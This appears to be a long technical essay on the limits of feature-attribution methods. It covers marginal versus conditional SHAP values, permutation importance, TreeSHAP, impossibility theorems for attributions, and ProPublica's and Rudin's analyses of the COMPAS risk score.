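But the same behaviour can make a model look biased when it isn't. Popoola and Sheppard imagine two approved loan applicants who differ only in their protected group. In the explanations, debt counts more heavily against one applicant, and income counts more in favour of the other. Popoola and Sheppard interpret this as the model applying different criteria to the two groups. With conditional values, a model that doesn't use the group could also produce this difference. In the example above, an applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 gets the same output as the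 applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 2, but x₁'s attribution is 1.55 instead of 1.1. Their marginal values would be identical, so a difference between marginal explanations would be evidence that the model uses the group.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third formula for v, the expected output if someone intervened in the world to set the known features to their values. Whether x₂ gets credit then depends on why the features are correlated. If x₂ causes x₁, x₂'s value is again 0.9, because raising x₂ would raise x₁, which would raise the output. If x₁ causes x₂, or something else causes both, x₂'s value is zero. For a model that uses income but not education, education would get credit to the extent that it raises income. This is a sensible answer for someone deciding whether to study, but it requires knowledge of cause and effect that a lender's data may not provide.

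### An input that never occurs

Marginal replacement has the opposite weakness. Suppose two yes-or-no features are always equal in the data, so that half the applicants are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). A model gives these outputs:

| Input | Output | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 50% |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 50% |
| (1, 0) | 5 | none |
| (0, 1) | 0 | none |

We explain the output of 1 at (1, 1). The average output in the data is 0.5. If only x₁ = 1 is known, marginal replacement fills in x₂ with 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so v = (5 + 1)/2 = 3. If only x₂ = 1 is known, v = (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The marginal attributions are

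φ₁ = [(3 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)]/2 = 1.5

φ₂ = [(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 3)]/2 = −1

Conditional replacement always fills in the matching value, so v is 1 as soon as either feature is known, and each feature gets 0.25.

The marginal values seem to show two features with strong, opposite effects, though the model's output stays between 0 and 1 for every real applicant. These values result from the output of 5 at (1, 0). If that output is c, the attributions are (c + 1)/4 and (1 − c)/4. No training or test example constrains c, so two models that agree about every applicant can have very different marginal explanations.

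By choosing c, someone who controls the model can produce any pair of attributions that add up to 0.5 without changing any real decision, and could use this to mislead an auditor. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that an adversary can exploit unrealistic queries to make SHAP and LIME explanations of a biased model look harmless.

Conditional values do not depend on c, but for the same reason they cannot distinguish between models that agree on the data. With these applicants, a model that uses only x₁ and a model that uses only x₂ both have conditional values of 0.25 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂. If a later applicant is the first to have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the two models will give different outputs, which the conditional values could not have shown in advance.

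Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found an extreme case in a standard data set of Boston house prices. Their linear regression, which included products of pairs of features, accounted for about 92% of the variation in prices on test data. For house 63, it predicted a price of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), close to the true price of 8.8, but the SHAP value for the property-tax rate was 448. Since the average price is about 22.5, the other attributions had to add up to about −465.

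Borgonovo and colleagues then looked at the predictions behind this number. Some were far outside the range of real prices, including one of about −1,000, presumably because the products of features became very large for combinations of values that no house has. An analyst with only query access can plot these predictions to quickly check whether a set of marginal values depends on absurd inputs.

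The same check showed little effect on the SHAP values of a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. A forest's prediction is an average of prices from its training data, so it cannot fall to −1,000, whatever the input.

### The same problem in permutation importance

Permutation importance shuffles one feature at a time without regard to the others, so it can create the same unrealistic inputs as marginal replacement. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

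Suppose the correct answers for the model in the table above are 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so that it makes no errors. Shuffling x₂ turns about a quarter of the rows into (1, 0), where the model outputs 5 instead of 1. The average squared error rises from 0 to 4. A model that always output 0.5 would have an error of 0.25, so an importance of 4 cannot reflect how much useful information x₂ provides.

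Hooker and Mentch tested the method on simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1, and feature 9 had a weight of 1.2. When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regressions ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked these two above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9. The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly, because a straight line fitted to the data continues in the right direction where there are no data.

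To show why forests go wrong, Hooker and Mentch trained them on an outcome that depended only on x₁, which was highly correlated with x₂. Where there were data, the forests' predictions followed x₁. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree's prediction came from whichever nearby cluster its splits happened to reach, so the forests' output there also depended on x₂. Shuffling moved many test points into those corners. The resulting importance for x₂ accurately describes the forest, but it matters only for inputs that hardly ever occur. Neural networks had a different problem in the corners, where their predictions varied widely from one training run to another.

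Hooker and Mentch recommend alternatives that avoid these regions, such as drawing the shuffled feature from its distribution given the others, or training a new model without the feature. These alternatives all need more computation and measure something slightly different. If two features carry the same information, a new model trained without one can use the other, so both may look unimportant. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing such features together to check whether they matter jointly.

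Borgonovo and colleagues propose a form of restricted shuffling. They convert each feature to a normal distribution, predict it from the other features, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the results back. In the Boston regression, ordinary shuffling gave the share of land zoned for large plots an importance of about 220. This is more than twice the variance of the prices (about 84), so the shuffled model did far worse than a constant guess. Restricted shuffling reduced the importance to 0.72. Another of their methods, which generates artificial copies of the features, reduced it only to 54. They prove that both methods reproduce the data's distribution under an assumption about how the features depend on one another. Because the two results differ so much, a user should probably check that assumption before relying on either.

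### A credit model and a search for genes

Chen and colleagues argue that neither kind of replacement is better in general. They compared the two on a logistic regression trained on LendingClub loans to predict whether a borrower would default. The model calculates the log odds of default as a weighted sum of the features. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value. They then set the top-ranked feature to its average value, then the next, for up to ten features, and recorded the predicted log odds after each change.

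The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. The conditional ranking often selected features that were merely correlated with important ones, and changing these had little or no effect on the model's output. Chen and colleagues conclude that an applicant who wants to know what to change needs an explanation that is "true to the model".

The experiment illustrates this argument more than it tests it. In a linear model, the marginal value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its weight and μᵢ its average. Setting the feature to its average lowers the log odds by exactly this amount, so no other ranking could have done better. The experiment also shows that the conditional ranking does much worse on real loan data.

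The experiment also leaves out much of what an applicant needs. The features included age, which nobody can set to the average, and no applicants took part. Someone who reduces their debt may also change other features. It concerns the model's output and doesn't address the reasons a lender must give by law.

Chen and colleagues got the opposite result in another experiment. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with leukaemia, chose 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by the average size of their conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values. Conditional values spread credit across a correlated group, which is useful to a biologist looking for genes to test, who doesn't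 care which member of the group the regression picked. Chen and colleagues call this being "true to the data".

Chen and colleagues replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads its weights across correlated features, and used ordinary marginal values. This recovered about as many of the genes as the conditional values had. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional values took six hours on a laptop.

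Conditional values are hard to compute because they require estimating how the features depend on one another, for every possible set of known features. Chen and colleagues assumed that the features followed a joint normal distribution, and other researchers have used neural networks to make this estimate. A conditional explanation of a loan model therefore also depends on a second model, of the applicants' features, which may have errors.

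Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for most uses of explainable AI, because the aim is usually to explain the model itself. The house-price case shows that following this advice also requires checking whether the queries are realistic, because even a correct account of what the model would do with people who do not exist is of little use to an applicant.

### What KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP cost

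The formula for Shapley values sums over every possible set of known features. Each set is called a *coalition*. A model with 12 features has 4,096 coalitions, and a model with 100 has more than 10³⁰.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced for use with any model, samples coalitions instead of going through them all. For each one, it keeps the known features, fills in the others from rows of background data and averages the model's outputs. It then fits a linear model to these averages, as LIME does, and the coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee prove that this works only with particular weights. A coalition of s features out of M gets the weight

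(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With 12 features, a coalition of 1 or 11 features has a weight of 1/12, and a coalition of 6 has a weight of about 1/3,000. LIME's weights fall steadily as more of the input changes, but these are as large for nearly empty coalitions as for nearly full ones. KernelSHAP is "local" in that it explains one prediction, but it does so by comparing the input with the whole background, so its values need not match the effect of a small change.

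In his experiment on census data, Patel used 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, which makes 60,000 queries for each explanation. Each explanation took about 2.5 seconds with a random forest on his own computer, which he considered too slow to explain the full test set of 16,281 people under all his conditions. An auditor who has to query a lender's system over the internet might be unable to make 60,000 queries per applicant.

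TreeSHAP, by Lundberg and colleagues, computes v(S) from the structure of the trees, without querying the model. It starts at the top of each tree. When a test uses a known feature, it follows the branch that the input would take. When the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training examples that went each way. It then adds up the weighted outputs of the leaves it reaches.

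Doing this separately for every coalition would take time proportional to T·L·2ᴹ, where T is the number of trees and L the largest number of end points in a tree. TreeSHAP processes all the coalitions in one pass by tracking the proportion of coalitions of each size that reaches each branch. This reduces the time to T·L·D², where D is the maximum depth. For 100 features and a depth of 10, the factor of 2¹⁰⁰ becomes 100. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining a prediction from 1,000 such trees in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP does not use sampling, so repeated runs give the same answer.

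Because this procedure uses the tree's internals, it can give different attributions for two trees that have identical outputs for every possible input. The training counts in a tree take some correlations into account, but which ones depends on the order of the tests. Suppose a programmer writes the model with outputs 0, 1, 5 and 0 as a tree, with the same applicants as before. If the tree tests x₁ first, the attributions at (1, 1) are 0.5 and 0. If it tests x₂ first, they are 1.25 and −0.75. Neither pair matches the marginal values (1.5 and −1) or the conditional ones (0.25 each).

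The example exaggerates the problem, because a training algorithm would not grow a branch for (1, 0), which no data would reach. But it shows that these attributions can depend on how a tree is arranged as well as on what it computes. KernelSHAP would give both trees the same values, apart from sampling noise. An engineer explaining thousands of a forest's predictions a day has good reason to accept this dependence because TreeSHAP is fast. Someone comparing two lenders' models, one of them a neural network, needs a method that treats both in the same way.

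### Regions where the two versions agree

Marginal and conditional values differ only because the features depend on one another. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for regions of the data where this dependence is weak. It splits the data with a small decision tree, choosing each split to reduce the disagreement between two kinds of explanation. It then calculates both explanations within each region, using only that region's background data.

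One of their examples has a feature X₃ that is always −1 or 1 and a feature X₄ that tends to be higher when X₃ is 1. Across all the data, a conditional explanation gives X₄ some of the credit for X₃'s effect. If we split the data by X₃, the two explanations agree, because X₃ is constant within each group and X₄ adds no information about it.

Herbinger and colleagues tested the method on hourly records of bicycle rentals, with three kinds of model. In this test they compared explanations that differ in the same way as marginal and conditional SHAP values, but not the SHAP values themselves. For plots of a single feature's effect, one split reduced the disagreement to 36–37% of its original size, and three levels of splits reduced it to 11–16%. For ordinary and conditional permutation importance, three levels reduced it to 2–5%.

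The method works best when effects change abruptly, for example between working days and weekends. If they change smoothly, it may need many regions, and a long list of regional explanations is hard to read. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 across their whole range, like x₁ and x₂ above, would probably need many narrow regions.

Splitting the data also changes what the attributions mean, because they now compare a person with others in the same region instead of with everyone. For example, the lender refuses every applicant with an income below 25. If those applicants form one region, the model's output is the same throughout, so the marginal and conditional values agree and are all zero. The applicant with an income of 24 would learn that neither income nor debt set them apart from their region, but not that one more unit of income would have secured the loan.

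## A proof that some attributions can do no better than guessing

A refused applicant who sees a SHAP value for income will probably want to know what a higher income would do. SHAP instead compares the applicant with a whole background data set. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if the model could be any reasonably flexible neural network, a user who relies on SHAP or on integrated gradients, a popular method, may do no better than guessing about the model's behaviour near the input. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

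### Integrated gradients

Instead of taking the gradient only at the input, *integrated gradients* averages it along a straight line from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the input. It then multiplies each feature's average by the distance that the feature has moved:

φⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

Here x is the input, b is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The method is post-hoc and local but not model-agnostic, because it needs gradients.

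For example, suppose f = x₁²x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Along the line from the baseline to the input, both features equal α, so the gradient is (2α², α²) and integrated gradients attributes 2/3 to x₁ and 1/3 to x₂. SHAP with the same baseline gives 1/2 to each feature, because neither can raise the output without the other. The two methods divide the output differently but share two properties.

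- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. Lundberg and Lee's "local accuracy" is the same property.
- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

For a model that is such a sum, every complete and linear method gives feature j the same value, which is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ over the baseline.

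### Three curves

With one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the attribution is simply f(1) − f(0).

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3t − 2t² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| t(1 − t) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The models t and 3t − 2t² have the same prediction and the same attribution at the input t = 1, so the user cannot tell them apart. But raising t slightly above 1 raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second, which peaks at 1.125 when t = 0.75 and is falling by t = 1. The attribution correctly gives the total change in output from the baseline to the input, but it doesn't show whether the output would rise or fall if t increased slightly.

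As t goes from 0 to 1, the output of t(1 − t) rises from 0 to 0.25 and returns to 0, so the total change is zero even though the model depends on t.

A nearer baseline would help. With a baseline of 0.9, the attributions for t and 3t − 2t² are 0.1 and −0.08, which have the right signs. But the user could get these numbers by querying the model twice and subtracting.

### The theorem and its proof

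Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. The user picks a feature, a range around the input (say 0.9 to 1.1) and two possible behaviours in that range, such as rising and falling. The user then sees the attributions and decides between the two behaviours using any rule, including one that involves tossing a coin.

A rule's *specificity* is its probability of answering "rising" when the model rises, and its *sensitivity* is its probability of answering "falling" when the model falls. Both scores refer to the model on which the rule does worst. For every complete and linear method and every rule, the theorem is

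specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attributions and tosses a fair coin scores 0.5 on each, and someone who always answers "falling" scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Both totals are 1, and nobody can guarantee a higher total by looking at the attributions.

The proof constructs two models with opposite behaviour and the same attributions. Suppose the first model's output is 2 − t for t between 0.9 and 1.1, so it falls as t increases. With a baseline of 0, the attribution at t = 1 is f(1) − f(0) = 1 − f(0). Below the range, we can draw a straight line from the output of 1.1 at t = 0.9 to any output we like at t = 0. Choosing f(0) = 0 gives an attribution of 1, and choosing f(0) = 6 gives −5. We can do the same for a model that rises within the range, so every attribution is compatible with both behaviours. Both models ignore any other features, which get attributions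 of zero.

The rule therefore receives identical attributions for both models and must output "falling" with the same probability q. Its specificity is at most 1 − q and its sensitivity is at most q, so their sum is at most 1.

The construction works only if part of the baseline lies outside the range. A single row of SHAP's background data outside it is enough, as is the usual all-black image. The set of possible models must also include ones that have the specified behaviour within the range and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions. The proof covers marginal SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional ones but leave it to future work.

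They mention a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured result. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because it assumes continuous features, whereas a criterion is either in force or not. But the inference is still unsafe. Suppose there are two criteria, and the result is 0 when both or neither are in force and 1 when exactly one is. Compared with a baseline of no criteria, each has a Shapley value of (1 − 1)/2 = 0, yet when both are in force, dropping either one changes the result from 0 to 1.

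### How often the attributions mislead

The theorem is about a rule's worst-case performance. A rule that worked for 99% of the networks people train could still fail by that measure, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance.

They first considered the curves axⁿ − x at the input x = 1, where n is fixed and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For baselines whose average xⁿ is between 1/2 and 1, they report that the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for 25% to 50% of the curves. These curves are far too simple for the main theorem to apply.

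This result depends on the baseline. The calculation assumes that the baseline's average x is zero, but the formal statement omits this condition. If n = 2 and the baseline is −0.8 half the time and 0.8 the other half, the signs disagree for about 31% of the curves. If the baseline is always 0.8, which is close to the input, they disagree for about 2%.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight data sets, of which five were tables (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three were image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). They trained ten networks on each data set and explained 20 test inputs per network. Average accuracy on the seven classification tasks was between 80% and 100%.

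To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output at 20 points. They then checked whether the attributions could answer two questions:

- Does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it?
- Does moving the feature change the output unusually strongly?

SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better. None of these three is both complete and linear. On images, every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the gradient is more informative on tabular data because networks trained on it can be quite simple. They report curves without summary scores, so it is hard to say exactly how close to guessing the methods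 came.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested direction by predicting that raising a feature would raise the output if its attribution was above some threshold. The weakness of this test is that the prediction can fail even for a linear model. A feature with weight w has attribution w(x − b), where b is the baseline, so a feature with a positive weight has a negative attribution whenever it is below the baseline. If the inputs are spread evenly around the baseline, the attribution has the same sign as the weight only half the time, although a user could recover w exactly by dividing the attribution by x − b.

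Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, observed a related pattern in a linear regression that predicted countries' life expectancy. The gradient and SmoothGrad returned the model's weights, while integrated gradients and KernelSHAP returned the weights multiplied by the inputs. This may be why, in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, integrated gradients generally did worse with an average baseline than with one that set every feature to its minimum, since no input lies below the minimum.

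Bilodeau and colleagues point out that researchers read attributions by their signs, so the experiment is a good reason for caution about this common practice. It is weaker evidence that the attributions of trained networks contain no usable information. The LIME results are also hard to generalize, because the team tested a version that sampled close to the input and did not use the default bins. In the image tests each feature was a single pixel, so larger patches might give different results.

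### Querying the model about the change of interest

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define their question precisely and then query the model about it. For example, the applicant with an income of 24 and a debt of 3 can use a single query to check whether an income of 25 would be enough. A KernelSHAP explanation takes far more queries and would not answer that question.

Showing that no change within some range matters is much harder. For this task, Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple test that queries random points in the range and reports an effect if the output is ever above its original value. The test never gives a false alarm, but it can miss an effect. To limit this risk, the user has to know a number L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the features. If p features can each rise by up to δ, they calculate that n queries detect a rise of ε in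 the output with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − (2ε/Lδ)ᵖ)ⁿ

Their example has ten features (perhaps the pixels of a watermark), with L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. They estimate that roughly 20,000 queries give a 90% chance of detection.

This formula assumes that the highest output lies well inside the range. If it lies in a corner, where every feature is at its upper limit, the region a query must hit can be half as wide in each direction. The 2ε in the formula then becomes ε, which makes a large difference when there are many features.

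| Features changed together | Queries for a 90% chance, peak well inside the range | Queries for a 90% chance, peak in a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 224 | about 7,200 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22.5 million |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method based on queries can avoid this exponential growth in the worst case. Queries also cannot establish L, because the output might have a narrow spike between the points the user has tried. The lender's rule has no finite L, since its output jumps from 0 to 1 at an income of 25. Testing a specific change therefore takes few queries, but a guarantee about a whole range requires prior knowledge of the model.

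### What the user must already know

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study how much prior knowledge an explanation requires. They start with a class of functions that the model might be, given what the user knows. Seeing the prediction narrows the class to the functions that make the same prediction for this input. Seeing the explanation narrows it again, to those that would also receive the same explanation. They call the explanation *informative* if this last step reduces the class's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class F can match random labels:

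Rₙ(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ]

The xᵢ are n random inputs, and each label σᵢ is −1 or +1 with equal probability.

Ruling out a few functions is not enough. A decision tree's zero gradient, for example, rules out only the trees with a threshold exactly at the input, and the remaining trees can fit random labels as well as the full set could. An explanation that only repeats the prediction rules out no functions, even though it is perfectly faithful.

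| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with a bounded gradient that changes at a bounded rate |
| Marginal SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | | A tree of any depth |
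| Some input with a different decision | A tree of any depth, or any differentiable function | A tree of limited depth |
| Nearest input with a different decision | | A tree of any depth, or any differentiable function |

The two kinds of explanation that are informative even for very complex models each describe a whole region. If raising the applicant's income to 25 is the smallest change that would get them approved, the model refuses everyone who differs from the applicant by less than that. Knowing only that the applicant would be approved with an income of 60 gives no such guarantee. Günther and colleagues note that practical counterfactual software searches for a close input with a different decision but does not guarantee that it is the nearest.

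SHAP fails for deep trees even though it uses the model's outputs at points far from the input. Marginal SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can produce any outputs at a finite set of other points, using leaves small enough to contain no point that shares a feature value with the input.

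"Uninformative" is a technical term here and can mislead. Most people would find an anchor useful if 95% of the applicants it covers get the same decision. But the definition counts such an anchor as uninformative for deep trees, because a deep tree could still give any combination of decisions for a finite sample of those applicants.

The definition also concerns the model's behaviour at other inputs. For a sum of single-feature functions, SHAP correctly gives how far each feature's contribution to this prediction is above or below its average. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is still uninformative if those functions are trees of any depth. They consider the objection that a local explanation should only have to account for one decision. They reply that explanation methods also probe the model at other inputs, and that a method is hard or impossible to judge formally if every explanation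 stands alone.

One remedy is to publish a guarantee of stability with the explanation. Suppose a user learns that the slope at t = 1 is −1, and that within 0.25 of this point the slope changes by at most 4 per unit of t. The slope cannot rise above zero between 0.75 and 1.25, so the user knows that raising t from 1 to 1.25 will lower the output. The curve 3t − 2t² satisfies this guarantee. For functions with bounded gradients, Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are informative with such a guarantee but not without one.

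They conclude that local explanations in their current form are unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. An auditor would still need some way to check the developer's word. Even then, their definition shows only whether an explanation contains any information, not whether it contains enough to be useful. A later paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), adds that people need expert knowledge to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly, because the intuitive reading is often wrong.

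### No linear explanation fits everywhere

Han and colleagues derive a more general limit by treating explanation as curve fitting. They show that eight common methods fit a linear model to the black box but differ in where they fit it and how they measure error. The gradient method uses a vanishingly small neighbourhood around the input, and SmoothGrad adds normally distributed noise to the input. Integrated gradients shrinks the whole input towards zero by a random factor, while LIME and KernelSHAP set random features to zero.

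The "no free lunch" theorem for explanations states that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another, unless the model is as simple as the explanation. For example, no straight-line explanation of 3t − 2t² fits everywhere between 0 and 1. The gradient at t = 1 gives the line 2 − t, which is exact at that input but wrong by 2 at t = 0. Integrated gradients gives the line t, which is exact at both ends but wrong by 0.5 in the middle. The line with the smallest maximum error over the whole range, t + 0.25, is still wrong by 0.25 at t = 0, 0.5 and 1.

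The theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, since the unavoidable error is defined as the worst error of the best simple model. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the theorem guarantees a failure only in some neighbourhood, which may not be one the user cares about. Their own theorem concerns the neighbourhood the user asked about.

The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanations. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data. They altered the features each method ranked least important, which should hardly change the output if the ranking is good. Integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP did best when these features were set to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead. An erasure test that replaces features with zeros therefore favours methods that do the same,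 even if the user wants to know the effect of small changes.

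## ProPublica's statistical model of the COMPAS risk score

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to query the model about the change of interest, which requires access to the model. Outsiders cannot query COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), keeps the formula secret. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016, it had only one county's records of past scores. It fitted a regression to them and reported that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants even after adjustment for age, criminal history and other factors.

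The regression is a model-agnostic *global surrogate* for COMPAS, fitted to a whole data set of scores. But ProPublica could not choose COMPAS's inputs, so it could not alter one fact about a defendant and see whether the score changed.

COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (2026) examines its accuracy at a jail in New Mexico.

### The data and the regression

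ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* draws on a public records request for the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial, because the county mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release. It then matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of 400 randomly chosen cases.

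COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10. ProPublica counted 1 to 4 as low and 5 to 10 as "higher", because Northpointe's guide says medium and high scores both attract more interest from supervision agencies. It then fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants. In this model, each weight multiplies the odds of a higher score by a fixed factor.

| Feature | Weight | Odds of a higher score multiplied by |
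|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 | 1.61 |
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 | 3.70 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 | 0.26 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 1.31 |
| Female | 0.221 | 1.25 |
| Charged with a misdemeanour | −0.311 | 0.73 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 | 1.99 |

The regression also had weights for four other racial categories. From these results, PropPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. In a similar regression for COMPAS's separate violent-crime score, with 4,020 defendants, the figure was 77%.

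The 45% figure applies to a man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offences and does not reoffend. In the model, his chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. With ten prior offences, the chances are 76% and 84%, so a Black defendant is only about 10% more likely than a white one to get a higher score.

Reoffending within two years cannot be an input to COMPAS, because it happens after the scoring. ProPublica included it in its regression because Black defendants in the data reoffended more often, and it wanted to know whether that accounted for their higher scores. Its *Technical Response to Northpointe* describes the regression as a search for a relationship between race and high scores that the other factors could not explain, which is a more modest aim than reconstructing the COMPAS formula. But a claim about defendants "with similar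 characteristics" still depends on how the regression measures similarity, and the regression treats any two people aged 25 to 45 as the same age.

### How a regression can assign an effect of age to a group

Suppose a score is 4, 1 or 0 for people whose ages we code as 0, 1 and 2, and ignores which group they belong to. Everyone in group A has age 1. Half of group B has age 0 and the other half has age 2. An analyst who has only the records fits a regression that is linear in age and adds a fixed amount for group B. The best fit is

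score = 3 − 2 × age + 1 × (1 for group B, 0 for group A)

| Group | Age | True score | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 − 2 + 0 = 1 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 |

The regression reproduces every score exactly, but it gives group B an extra point that is not in the formula. In a regression of this form, the group's weight is the gap between the groups' average scores, minus the part that the straight line attributes to the difference in their average ages. The average scores are 2 for group B and 1 for group A, and the average age is 1 in both, so the regression attributes the whole gap to group membership. The gap actually arises because the score falls steeply between ages 0 and 1 and slowly after that, which raises the average for a group with a wide spread of ages.

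The regression would predict 2 instead of 1 for a member of group B with age 1. One query would expose the error, but the records contain no such person. The records are equally consistent with a formula that gives group B an extra point.

If the groups overlap in age, a better regression can solve the problem. Suppose each group has three people and group B has one at each age. The straight-line regression now adds two-thirds of a point for group B while still accounting for 93% of the variation in scores. A regression with a separate weight for each age fits the scores perfectly and adds nothing for group B. The analyst therefore needs records of comparable people in both groups and a regression flexible enough to capture the effect of age.

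### The shape of the age effect

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue that ProPublica's regression made this kind of mistake. They repeated the regression on slightly modified data and also found a large weight for race, so they dispute ProPublica's interpretation of the result, not the calculation.

They started from the formula for the violent score in Northpointe's guide for practitioners. It adds weighted terms for current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, education and work, and failure to comply with past court orders or supervision. It has no term for race. Only the two age terms can lower the score, so at any given age the lowest scores should belong to people with no criminal history whose first arrest is the current one. If the formula were linear in age, as the guide states, these scores would lie along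 a straight line.

The lowest COMPAS scores at each age lie along a curve. The lowest general score, before conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, falls by 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 up to about 50 and by 0.021 after that. The lowest violent score falls by 0.205 per year up to about 22 and by only 0.026 after 48.

ProPublica's three age bands cannot match the shape of either curve. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants, both in the middle band. On the estimated curve, a 27-year-old's general score is 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old's because of age alone. A regression that treats them as the same age has to account for this difference through other variables, which include race. The under-25 band is also too wide. On the estimated curve, an 18-year-old's violent score is about 0.92 points higher than a 24-year-old's.

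This part of the objection would hold even if the score fell with age in a straight line, because each age band would still contain people with different scores, and the model could attribute some of the difference to race. The curve matters because it contradicts the guide and lets Rudin and colleagues subtract an estimate of the age effect from the score and examine what remains.

They tried to predict the remainder from criminal history with four kinds of model, each with and without race as a feature. For the general score, the root-mean-square error ranged from 0.521 to 0.573 without race and from 0.506 to 0.562 with it. Because adding race hardly improved the predictions, they hypothesise that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

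A "weak" dependence on race could be larger than the word suggests. Including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, four for each score, by about 2% to 3%. In the linear model of the general score, the error fell from 0.573 to 0.562. An average gap of 0.22 points between two groups would produce this reduction if the groups were of equal size and did not differ in the other features. On the estimated curve, a difference of about four years in age has the same effect for someone under 33. The comparison undermines the claim that race must matter to the score, but does not show that the remaining gap is negligible.

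### What the estimate of the age effect assumes

The lower edge shows the age effect only if some people of nearly every age have the lowest possible value on every other input. Rudin and colleagues could at least partly check this for criminal history, but they lacked data for the 12 questionnaire items on education and work and the 10 on substance abuse. If nearly everyone under 22 gained points for not having a steady job, the lower edge would be too high at those ages, and a linear effect of age would look curved.

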